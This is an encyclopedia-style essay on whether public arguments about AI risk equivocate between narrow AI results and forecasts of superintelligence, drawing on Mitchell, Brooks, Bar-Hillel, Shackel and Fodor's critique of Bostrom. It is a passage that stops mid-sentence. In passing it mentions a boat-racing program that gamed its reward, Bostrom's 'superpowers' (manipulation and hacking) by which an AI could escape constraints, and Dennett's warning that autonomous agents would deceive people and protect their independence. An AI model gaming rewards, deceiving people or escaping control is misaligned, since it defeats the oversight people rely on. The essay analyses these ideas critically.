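# Narrow AI results and claims about superintelligence: equivocation in public arguments about AI risk

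## The two claims and what it means to equivocate between them

Public arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often join two claims. One is that a program achieved a particular result, such as beating the world chess champion, passing a medical exam or finding a flaw in some software. The other is a forecast about machines that would outdo people at nearly everything, and that people might therefore be unable to control. Either claim could be true while the other is false. The dispute is over how a speaker gets from the result to the forecast, and whether the speaker uses "AI" and "intelligence" in the same sense throughout.

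### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Most current AI systems come from machine learning. Engineers set up a program with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure alters those numbers until the program does well on examples or earns a high score, so nobody has to write out rules for the task. The term describes how people build a system, not how much the system can do. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mostly on fast search and on chess knowledge its programmers put in by hand. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Although they were built differently, neither program could do an unrelated task such as booking a train ticket.

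Both are narrow AI, meaning systems that perform one task or a small range of tasks, however well. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also classify search engines, voice assistants and self-driving car software as narrow AI. They add that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with the board in view of its cameras, and that even the best chess program could not navigate to city hall.

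General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings, including unfamiliar ones (whether it is a single capacity is disputed). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that has this ability, usually at about the human level, but definitions differ. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, mean AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a stricter standard, on which an AGI must behave just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks the idea has no essential tie to human beings. A system could meet one of these definitions and miss another, so we learn little from a claim that AGI has arrived, or is decades off, unless the speaker says which definition they are using. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots,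 make the choice of definition harder because they write software, draft letters and answer exam questions, which is a wide range of tasks for systems labelled "narrow".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established the usage, uses the word for an intellect that is far better than people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition leaves open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious, but it requires breadth. Bostrom notes that bats beat people at reading sonar, calculators at arithmetic and chess programs at chess, but that the deeper issues arise only with machines general enough to replace people in every domain.

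Not everyone keeps to Bostrom's definition. Müller and Cannon (2021) quote it in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, but a few pages later they write that "there are superintelligent AI systems now", meaning game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. They have a good reason, since they want to ask why programs so far ahead of people at a game pose no threat to humanity. But by Bostrom's definition no superintelligent system existed when they wrote, and a reader who saw only that phrase would badly misunderstand the state of AI at the time.

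### A chess argument

To equivocate is to use one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion only seems to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a familiar example: death is the end of life, and the end of life is happiness, so death must be happiness. "End" means a stopping point in the first premise and a purpose in the second. Few people would fall for this argument, but the next one is a little more tempting.

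1. The chess program is more intelligent than any human at chess.
2. Humans cannot control what is more intelligent than they are.
3. So humans cannot control the chess program.

The second line omits the words "at chess". Müller and Cannon use subscripts to separate two senses of "intelligence" in a different argument. Here, the subscript *c* stands for skill at chess and *g* for general intelligence.

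1. The chess program is more intelligent*c* than any human.
2. Humans cannot control what is more intelligent*g* than they are.
3. So humans cannot control the chess program.

Each premise is now respectable. The one about chess is a fact, and the one about control, though open to doubt, is a serious idea that much of the writing on superintelligence relies on. But the conclusion no longer follows, because the program has property *c* and the warning about control concerns property *g*.

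The argument persuades only while the two senses stay mixed. If the speaker uses *c* throughout, the argument is valid, but the premise about control becomes the claim that humans cannot control anything that beats them at chess. That is false, since a person who loses to a phone app can still close it. If the speaker uses *g* throughout, the argument is still valid, but now the chess program must surpass people across the board, and winning at chess gives no reason to think it does. As Müller and Cannon point out, a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, not even what the pieces look like.

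Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, argues that a person equivocates when, on every reading that makes her argument valid, she lacks reasons for at least one premise. He rejects the view that equivocation is a mistake in logic, and his account is more useful for public debate. Suppose a biology teacher argues that bats are mammals and bats fly, so some mammals fly. "Bat" is ambiguous, but this is not equivocation, because the teacher has reasons for both premises when "bat" means the animal. Someone who argued that bats are mammals and bats have handles, so some mammals have handles, would be equivocating, because nobody has reasons for both premises on any single meaning of "bat".

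So critics cannot always tell from the words alone whether someone is equivocating. Stoneham adapts an example in which a speaker argues that equality between people is impossible because individuals differ, that socialism presupposes equality, and that socialism is therefore mistaken. "Equality" might mean sameness of outcome or sameness of treatment. Whether she equivocates depends on whether she can defend both premises using the same meaning, and the only way to find out is to ask her.

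On Stoneham's account, a speaker can equivocate in a single assertion by intending a word in one sense while having reasons that support the sentence only in another. For example, someone equivocates if they say that machines are now more intelligent than people, mean in every domain, and offer a list of game victories when asked for evidence.

The speaker may also be clear about what she means. According to Macagno (2011), equivocation deceives because the speaker gives a word a special meaning and the hearer draws the conclusion that the ordinary meaning would support. An engineer who says that a new model is "more intelligent" because it scored higher on a set of test questions may know exactly how little she is claiming, but her audience may not.

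### Ambiguous words, vague words, weak evidence and convenient retreats

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguous words such as "bat", which has two separate meanings, from vague words such as "bald", which has one meaning and an unclear boundary. Arguments about AI require both concepts. "General" is vague in the way that "bald" is. A program that plays three board games is narrow, and a machine that could do every job a person can do would be general, but nobody can name the exact number of skills at which one becomes the other. It would be a mistake to infer that the difference is unreal, or to reason, as in the old puzzle of the heap, that one more skill never turns a narrow system into a general one and that general systems are therefore impossible.

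"Intelligent" may not be ambiguous in the way "bat" is. The same encyclopedia entry describes words that are merely unspecific, such as "aunt", which covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without having two meanings. "More intelligent" may simply leave out "at what". If so, a critic who insists that the word has two dictionary senses is overstating the case, but the chess argument still fails, because the evidence is only about chess and the warning about control depends on the system being more intelligent at nearly everything.

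*The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998) takes an argument from the logician Charles Hamblin that is a closer model than "bat". The argument is that whatever the law prescribes is obligatory, and people should disapprove when someone fails to do what is obligatory, so they should disapprove when someone fails to do what the law prescribes. "Obligatory" seems to shift in meaning from legal duty to moral duty. But according to the same paper, before charging someone with equivocation, a critic should check whether the distinction is apt and whether the other side has a reasonable defence. Someone who believes in a general moral duty to obey the law has such a defence, and once she states it, her opponents must argue with her about law and morality instead of the meaning of "obligatory".

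Drawing a weak inference from evidence is a different mistake from equivocating. In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion. In an inductive argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains, they give it some degree of support but never the maximum. For example, most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates probably eats olives. Someone might similarly argue that because programs overtook people at chess, then at Go, then at one task after another, they will in time overtake people at nearly everything. No word changes its meaning in this argument, but it may still be poor, for instance if the tasks listed all have clear rules and quick feedback and most human work does not. In that case it lacks evidence, and a more varied list of tasks would strengthen it. More victories at chess would not help the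 equivocal argument about control, because its fault is a change of meaning.

Philosophers do not agree on how to distinguish deduction from induction, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* recommends dropping the distinction and asking directly whether we should accept an argument's conclusion. This approach suits forecasts about AI, which nobody can prove. Someone who objects to a forecast therefore has to show that its support is weak, not just that it does not follow with certainty.

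The motte-and-bailey move differs from equivocation, though the two can look alike, because it concerns how people use a set of claims over time. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, took the name from a type of medieval castle. Its owner lives on the bailey, which is pleasant land that is hard to defend. When attackers come, he withdraws to the motte, a dank but easily defended stone tower on a mound, and he returns to the bailey when they give up. Shackel accused postmodernist writers of asserting something exciting about truth or reality, falling back on something trivial when challenged, and returning to the exciting claim once the critic had gone. The blogger Scott Alexander helped to spread the term and restated the idea in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Slate Star Codex, 2014).

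People who use the phrase often treat it as the name of a fallacy. Shackel rejected that in a later post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog. He wrote that a doctrine is a body of claims, not an argument, and that people can retreat from a bold claim to a modest one without changing the meaning of any word. But the doctrine gives people an opportunity to commit a fallacy by presenting arguments for the modest claim as if they supported the bold one. He states the crudest form as "Motte, therefore Bailey".

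In the AI debate, the modest claim might be that software keeps beating people at more tasks, and the bold one that machines will soon escape human control. A speaker makes the move by telling audiences the bold claim but defending only the modest one when an expert objects. So does a sceptic who tells audiences that AI poses no grave danger but, when questioned, defends only the point that today's chatbots make silly mistakes. Shackel allows the charge against a group as well as against one person, provided its members profess the same doctrine. An engineer who reports a test score and a campaigner who warns of extinction may share no doctrine, in which case the charge does not apply to them as a group.

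### Stating the link

Critics object when people move from a claim about narrow results to a claim about general intelligence or superintelligence without saying what connects the two. We call this step the slide. The reverse slide is the move from the limits of present systems to the conclusion that AI, present or future, poses no grave risk, again without saying what connects them.

Moving from a narrow result to a conclusion about superintelligence is equivocation when only a shared word connects them. If the speaker adds a premise linking the two, the argument becomes an ordinary inference that can be judged on the evidence. For the chess program, the premise might be that any system able to beat every human at chess can also find ways to stop people switching it off. This is an empirical claim, and anyone can show that it is false by switching off a chess program. Other linking premises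 are much harder to dismiss, such as the claim that training a system on many kinds of task improves it at tasks it wasn't trained on.

Stating the premise does not make it true. But a speaker who leaves it out has not necessarily equivocated, since people often leave premises unstated. Stoneham's test is whether she could defend the argument with one meaning held fixed, so a fair critic would ask her that before accusing her of equivocation.

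Critics hold that public arguments about AI risk regularly equivocate between the two claims, and that much of their persuasive force comes from the vocabulary. Some critics see this as an example of what the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the first-step fallacy, which is treating any improvement in a program as progress towards full AI. Defenders reply that they infer the claim about superintelligence from a record of results, using linking premises that they can state and support. A third group, which includes Chilson and Schwitzgebel, thinks that both sides wrongly place intelligence on a single line from narrow to general to superhuman. On this group's view, excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assumptions about the rest, and a few obvious blunders do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

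They disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether success on one kind of task predicts success on others. If it does, even roughly, the defenders have a premise that links the two claims. The second is whether grave danger depends on general intelligence, or whether a system with a few powerful skills could cause it. The third is whether people without technical training are easier to mislead on these matters than specialists are, or whether specialists confuse the two claims too.

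## The case that public arguments slide from narrow results to superintelligence

Hardly anyone has made the chess argument in the bare form given above. Critics mostly object to habits of speech. A programmer names a program after a human skill, a company calls its product a first step, or a newspaper describes a demonstration by what it might lead to. After enough of this, an audience may accept a forecast about superintelligence without asking what connects it to the results. Critics have described several ways this happens, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

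### Programs and tests named after human abilities

Programmers name the parts of a program to remember what each part is for. In the 1970s AI researchers liked names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott (1976) called these "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, because they describe what the programmer hopes the program will do. A researcher who labels the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to show. McDermott told him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he could convince anyone, himself included, that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. If the case looks weaker after the change, the original name had made it seem stronger than it was.

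McDermott, an AI researcher writing for his colleagues, thought the programmer was the person most likely to be fooled. In a short summary of McDermott's paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the complaint 45 years later. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies that she believes make the public, journalists and experts overconfident about AI, including "the lure of wishful mnemonics". One of her examples is Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds", and the company's website said that it "understands context and nuance in seven languages". Another example comes from David Silver,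 the lead researcher on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, who said that it was only towards the end of one match that AlphaGo thought it would win.

Silver was reporting something definite, since AlphaGo calculates an estimate of its chance of winning, but the verb implies much more. Similarly, a person who has read a medical textbook can say what it was about, notice that two chapters disagree and apply it to a patient. A listener who hears that Watson "reads" will tend to assume it can do some of this too. Mitchell makes the same point about "learning". We expect a person who has learned something to be able to use it in a different setting, but she points out that machine-learning researchers had a subfield, transfer learning, for getting machines to do this.

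She considers the reply that such words are only shorthand, and that IBM's scientists know Watson does not read as people do. She answers that the shorthand can still mislead the public and the press, and shape how experts think without their noticing. This is plausible, but her quotations show only that people talk this way, not how the talk affects anyone's beliefs.

Mitchell extends McDermott's point from programs to tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare systems, and they tend to name it after the skill they hope to measure. Tests named for question answering, reading comprehension and "general language understanding" were among the most cited when she wrote. The best programs had scored higher on all of them than the people tested, who were typically workers hired through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. CNN Business had already run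 the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

Mitchell objected that these tests covered only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after. Programs can also succeed on many of them by using shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that lead to the right answer without the skill being tested. For instance, a program asked whether one sentence follows from another can often score well by answering yes whenever the two share most of their words.

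In 2021 she wrote that machines were still far from the general abilities these benchmarks were named after, and she listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder than people expected. Since then chatbots have become ordinary consumer products. Developers usually gave the programs that topped the old tables extra training for each test, whereas a current chatbot will answer questions about a contract, a poem or a page of code that nobody prepared it for. "Reading" is a less wishful word for this than it was for Watson, because the system can do a wide range of things with a text, which nobody could have learned from a dataset's name.

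### "A first step"

In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple learning machine designed by Frank Rosenblatt. In the demonstration a computer learned to tell left from right after about fifty tries. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence".

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist, organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952 but was disappointed by his work in the field. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he observed that when a computer does something nobody thought it could do, even badly, people assume that a little more development will make it do the thing well. He called this reasoning the fallacy of the first step. He thought the distance from not doing something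 to doing it badly is usually much shorter than from doing it badly to doing it correctly.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longstanding critic of AI, borrowed the term from Bar-Hillel and widened it from progress on a single task to progress towards intelligence in general. He accused AI researchers of imagining a continuum with AI at the far end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus's version is the relevant one for claims about superintelligence, because a speaker who makes them changes the task as well as the standard.

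Mitchell lists this as the first of her four fallacies, "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". She writes that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they often assume the field is that much closer to general AI. She gives three examples from publicity. New Scientist recalled that people had hailed Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution". IBM described Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing". GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was described as a "step toward general intelligence".

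Mitchell doubts the continuum because, like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle has always been common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that nobody bothers to write down. Another of her four fallacies, which supports this view, is judging how hard a task is for machines by how hard people find it. Chess, Go and difficult mathematics turned out to be easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell asks for whom. The psychologist Gary Marcus had suggested charades as a game that is easy for people but would be much harder for machines. If Mitchell is right, victories at games that clever people find difficult are a poor sample of what general intelligence requires, and adding another such game hardly improves the sample.

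Mitchell has also put the claim more cautiously. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), she argued at a workshop in March 2021 that there may be significant differences between a chess computer's intelligence and a person's, and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This version is easier to defend. It leaves open that some narrow results are steps toward general intelligence, but anyone who says so would need to explain why.

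The later history of her three examples bears this out. Deep Blue's methods did not grow into a system that could do other things. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. GPT-3's successors, however, power ChatGPT and write software, translate, summarise and tutor. People had used nearly the same phrase about all three systems, but it fairly described at most one, and listeners could not tell from the phrase which one that would be. A better guide in 2020 would have been how many kinds of task a single model could already handle without being rebuilt.

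A forecast reached by first-step reasoning can still be true. The perceptron was a rudimentary ancestor of today's neural networks, some of which now talk, see and write. The Navy had no good reason to expect this in 1958, and it would have been wrong about the date by half a century. Bar-Hillel's own forecasting was no better. He believed high-quality machine translation was impossible, but in 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines.

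### Performance taken for competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, distinguishes performance, which is doing a particular task, from competence, the wider ability behind it. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume that she also knows roughly what a frisbee is for, what sort of weather people play in and whether the players are enjoying themselves. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) explains that performance and competence are closely linked in people, so we credit a program that labels the photograph correctly with background knowledge that it lacks.

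An employer who sees someone do one task well reasonably expects good work on similar tasks, because certain abilities tend to go together in people. It is a mistake to assume that the same abilities go together in a machine. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, adds that "think" and "intelligence" are what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, into which people pack many meanings.

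Brooks ties the mistake to fears about AI. In his 2017 *MIT Technology Review* essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he wrote that mistaken predictions lead people to fear things that are not going to happen, including AI that has different values from ours and might try to destroy us. He has kept to this view. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that overblown expectations are as old as the field, but have now "leaked out into the world at large".

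The frisbee example is out of date, because a current chatbot shown the photograph can say what a frisbee is made of and whether anyone should eat one. The general point still holds, since a system can answer those questions and fail at others that a person with the same knowledge would get right. But anyone making the point now has to find those failures by testing.

Bar-Hillel once ran such a test himself. In October 1967 he was due to tell a conference that a computer's good play over the first six or seven moves of a chess game was no evidence about the rest. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT announced that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt already played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel told the audience that he seemed to have been wrong, and afterwards went to MIT to play the program. It answered each move within a second or so,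 always with the standard reply. At the tenth move he deliberately played something no expert would recommend. The program took about a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win. This was only one game, and Forbes tells it from Bar-Hillel's side, but testing the program outside the situations it had been prepared for was a good method. Programmers later fixed this weakness, and a modern chess program would punish a move like his.

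A recent example is Microsoft's June 2025 post *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which announced the results of a diagnostic system. Microsoft's researchers had turned 304 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises. In each one, the doctor or program starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests at a stated cost and finally names a disease. Microsoft's system, which has a language model act as a panel of physicians, got up to about 85% of the cases right. Twenty-one practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20%.

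This is a striking result about diagnosis from written information. But the journal chooses these cases because they are unusually difficult, and the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, which they could use in a real clinic. Microsoft disclosed these limits and said that the system still needed testing on everyday complaints. The study did not compare the system with doctors on physical examination, treatment or the care of a patient over months. Since Bostrom's definition requires breadth, "medical superintelligence" is close to a contradiction in terms. A reader who saw only the title would think that Microsoft had measured a much broader ability than it had.

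### Authority borrowed from machine learning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement gave no reasons. It made news because of its signatories, who included the prize-winning AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies.

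Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, thinks such people are speaking outside their field. "Computer scientists often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology," he says in Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*. He thinks they are so absorbed in the mechanisms, and so impressed by their success, that they fail to place the technology in its social and historical setting. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Mueller blames the idea of AGI on three errors: supposing that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, attributing desires and a drive for self-preservation to machines that humans built, and assuming that superior calculation would bring unlimited physical power.

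His complaint about authority is strongest on the point about physical power. Knowing how to train a neural network gives a person little insight into how armies, courts or electricity companies would respond to a dangerous program, and a forecast of human extinction depends on those responses. But the forecast also depends on whether engineers can build such systems and whether they can control the systems' goals. Machine-learning researchers are the right people to ask about these technical questions, although they disagree with one another.

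Mueller also steps outside his own field when he discusses a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game and scored more points by circling the course than it could by finishing. He calls this the kind of glitch in the reward that programmers can fix. Researchers who worry about control cite the same behaviour as a reason for concern, because the programmers had not foreseen it. Mueller's assurance that people can reprogram a misbehaving machine is an observation about present systems. Extending it to much more capable ones without a further premise would be the same slide in reverse. He does offer a further premise that people can debate, which is that a data centre cannot maintain or power itself without human help.

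### Retreat to the modest claim

In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, the writer and blogger Rao (2021) accuses believers in AGI of a motte-and-bailey, the move Shackel described from a bold claim to a modest one and back. Rao calls AGI a leap of faith "that a series of mottes will converge to a bailey". The mottes are the programs that work, and the bailey is the general machine they are supposed to lead to. He compares this to believing that ever better aeroplanes will eventually amount to a time machine. He says that when sceptics object, believers accuse them of moving the goalposts.

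Of all the critics' charges, the one with the least evidence is that people make a bold claim, retreat under questioning and then return to it. Rao names nobody who did this, so he hasn't shown the move Shackel had in mind. His word "converge" suggests that his real target is Dreyfus's continuum. The defence of Watson that Mitchell anticipates comes closer. Customers hear that Watson reads every medical text in the world, and a critic who objects hears that "reads" is only a manner of speaking. But Mitchell says only that someone could offer this defence, and does not report that IBM did.

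Believers complain that critics move the goalposts, and critics can also defend whichever claim is convenient. In the late 1960s, Bar-Hillel said that, as far as anyone knew, only humans could converse intelligently. A critic would be moving the goalposts if they had set that standard and then decided, after chatbots arrived, that conversation never required much intelligence.

### Superintelligence in politics and company statements

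By 2023 heads of government were talking about superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, recalls that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and that President Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". Superintelligence also came up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. O'Shaughnessy, who trained in machine learning and was then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" encourages people to think that "breathtaking performance on some tasks is a prelude to more general humanlike intelligence".

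O'Shaughnessy does not say that the whole worry rests on a word, though. Much of the urgency, he writes, comes from extending a trend in which more data and computing power had produced steadily better systems. He treats this as a linking premise and replies that machine learning has seen many short-lived trends, that developers might run out of good text, and that investors might lose patience with the costs. He also took a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company might not start training its next model for some time, as a sign that further progress would need new technical breakthroughs. This was a dispute about evidence, and neither side relied on two senses of "intelligence". Three years later the models are much stronger, and each side can claim some support, because developers kept adding computing power and also found new training methods.

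Altman's testimony to Congress in 2023 drew the distinction between current and future AI that critics ask for. He proposed that governments license advanced AI, and said that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy objects that Altman used the distinction to change the subject, by talking about systems that his company might never build and brushing aside questions about privacy and copyright in the ones it was selling. Any fault would lie in what Altman chose to discuss, since a listener could understand the difference between current and future systems and still have no answer to the questions about current ones.

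Altman was less careful in a 2025 essay. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes him as writing that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity "is close to building digital superintelligence". In the same essay he wrote that ChatGPT was, in some big sense, already "more powerful than any human who has ever lived", and supported this by pointing to the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it. That figure measures the product's reach, and a printing press or a postal service might be more powerful than any human in the same sense. Most readers of an essay about superintelligence will take "powerful" to mean something other than reach.

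### Risk arguments addressed to the public

Most of the examples so far come from people who were selling something or reporting on it. If the critics are right about arguments for AI risk, the slide should also appear in texts written to warn the public. This section discusses too few of them to show how common the slide is, but enough to show that such texts differ a good deal.

The one-sentence statement of 2023 is the most open to misreading, because it refers to "AI" without specifying which kind. Its signatories were mainly thinking of future systems, while many of its readers, six months after the release of ChatGPT, would have thought of a chatbot. The statement contains no argument, so it can't contain an equivocal one. But those readers fit Macagno's description of a hearer who takes a word in its ordinary sense when the speaker meant a special one, and the statement has no linking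 premise that might have corrected them.

In a 2019 New York Times opinion piece, Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, imagines a "superintelligent climate control system" that has the job of restoring carbon dioxide to its old level and decides to do so by getting rid of people. He concludes, in the passage Mitchell quotes, that if we give a machine the wrong objective and it is more intelligent than us, "we lose". Russell says outright that the system is superintelligent, though "climate control system" may suggest something like a thermostat to a hasty reader. He is describing what would happen if people built such a machine, and in this passage he does not use any present program as evidence that they will. Mitchell rejects the argument because she doubts that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see what its instructions meant. Her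 objection is to the content of the argument, and it would stand even if everyone used their words consistently.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The petition first mentions the benefits of "innovative AI tools" and then separates these from superintelligence, which it describes as systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It cites no narrow results, and connects the present to the danger through leading companies' stated aim of building such systems within the coming decade. That aim is weak evidence that they will succeed, but it is enough for the petition's purpose, because people can reasonably ask a government to forbid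 an attempt without first proving that it would succeed.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025, begins with a narrow ability and reaches superintelligence within a few years. In the story, AI agents become better than the best human programmers, and their company uses them for AI research. They speed up the research, which produces better AI researchers, which speed it up further. This depends on the premise that skill at programming can be turned into faster progress in AI generally. Readers may well doubt that premise, because a good programmer is not always a good scientist, and experiments take time and computing power however clever the person who designs them. But *AI 2027* states the premise and defends it at length, so it does not slide from a narrow ability to superintelligence without an argument,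 whatever one thinks of its dates.

Defenders of the risk literature can therefore reply that the critics' examples mostly come from other people. An IBM executive's remarks, a CNN headline and the title of a Microsoft announcement were meant to impress customers, readers and investors, not to warn anyone. On the critics' side, AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly observes that companies have made the supposedly transformative effects of AGI central to their pitch for investment. Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* recalls that newspapers around the world trumpeted Deep Blue's 1997 victory as if a machine had dethroned the human brain. Those headlines exaggerated a chess result to make a good story bigger.

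This reply is largely right about who wrote the worst examples, but it doesn't clear the experts. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, himself declared in 1960 that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do "any work that a man can do". One can also accept everything the critics say about language and still be worried. At the workshop where Mitchell presented her fallacies, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished competence from intelligence much as Brooks does, and then warned against building autonomous agents, because they would have reasons to deceive people and to protect their own independence. He based the warning on what agents in general have reason to do, not on any machine's victory at a game.

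Critics can still argue that what people have already read affects how they interpret these texts. Someone who has read for years that computers think, read and understand may slide from narrow results to superintelligence when reading a petition, even one worded carefully to avoid that step. Only experiments on lay audiences could settle whether readers do this.

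## The charge that the main argument for extinction risk uses two senses of intelligence

Some critics think that "intelligence" changes its meaning in philosophers' detailed argument for extinction risk, as well as in easier targets such as headlines, company statements and hopeful names for programs. If they are right, better wording in newspapers would not help much, because the fault would lie in the reasoning that the newspapers simplify.

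These critics contrast general intelligence with instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal, whether or not the system examines that goal. This differs from the distinction between narrow and general intelligence, which concerns how many kinds of task a system can do. Instrumental intelligence can be narrow, as in a chess program, or very broad, as in a machine that could run a company and command an army, all to make as many paperclips as possible.

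AI researchers often define intelligence instrumentally, as a means to whatever ends an agent has. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the idea behind such definitions the "instrumentality thesis". One of its examples is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition is instrumental because it allows any goals, but a system would also have to be general to meet it. Much of the dispute is about whether a system could be general enough to be dangerous and still never question its goal.

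### Whether the self-improvement argument changes its meaning on the way

In a 1965 passage that Müller and Cannon quote, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

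Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets out the equation that Bostrom used to make this idea more exact:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it, and *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose that outside researchers contribute a fixed effort β and the system contributes an effort α*I*, proportional to its intelligence. If *R* is a constant *k*, intelligence grows at the rate (α*I* + β)/*k*. The larger *I* becomes, the faster it grows, so it rises exponentially.

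James Fodor thinks that the word has changed its meaning by the time Bostrom reaches this equation. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he finds three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book:

- breadth, the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform
- quantity, a single measurable amount of general mental effectiveness, rather like IQ
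- planning, or skill at prediction and at choosing means to ends.

Fodor numbers these senses of intelligence; the one-word labels are not his. Bostrom starts with breadth. A machine that beats people at all cognitive tasks must beat them at building AI, since that is a cognitive task. But to get acceleration he needs quantity, because the equation contains a single *I* whose growth depends on its own size. Fodor says Bostrom therefore faces a dilemma. If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, there may be no single amount of it to put into the equation. If it is a single quantity like IQ, a machine might have a great deal of it and still be useless at building AI. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski had also complained about vague uses of "intelligence" in such arguments, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had answered him.

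Fodor then rates the plausibility of four steps in Bostrom's story under each conception of intelligence. A "quick takeoff" is a jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or hours. The "superpowers" are six skills that Bostrom thinks would let a machine escape its constraints: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence.

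| Conception | Quick takeoff | All six superpowers | Absurd goals | Goals stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Very unlikely | Very likely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Quantity | Likely | Very unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Planning | Unclear | Very unlikely | Likely | Likely |

Fodor admits that the ratings are vague and subjective, but he thinks the pattern defeats the argument, since no conception of intelligence makes every outcome likely. The planning conception comes fairly close, because he rates only the superpowers unlikely under it. His reason is that scientific research, fluent language and the manipulation of people take much more than means-ends reasoning. That is true of a bare planner that receives a formal description of a problem and searches for a solution. It is much less clear for a system that meets Legg and Hutter's definition, because reaching goals in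 a wide range of environments would require it to learn a good deal about science and people.

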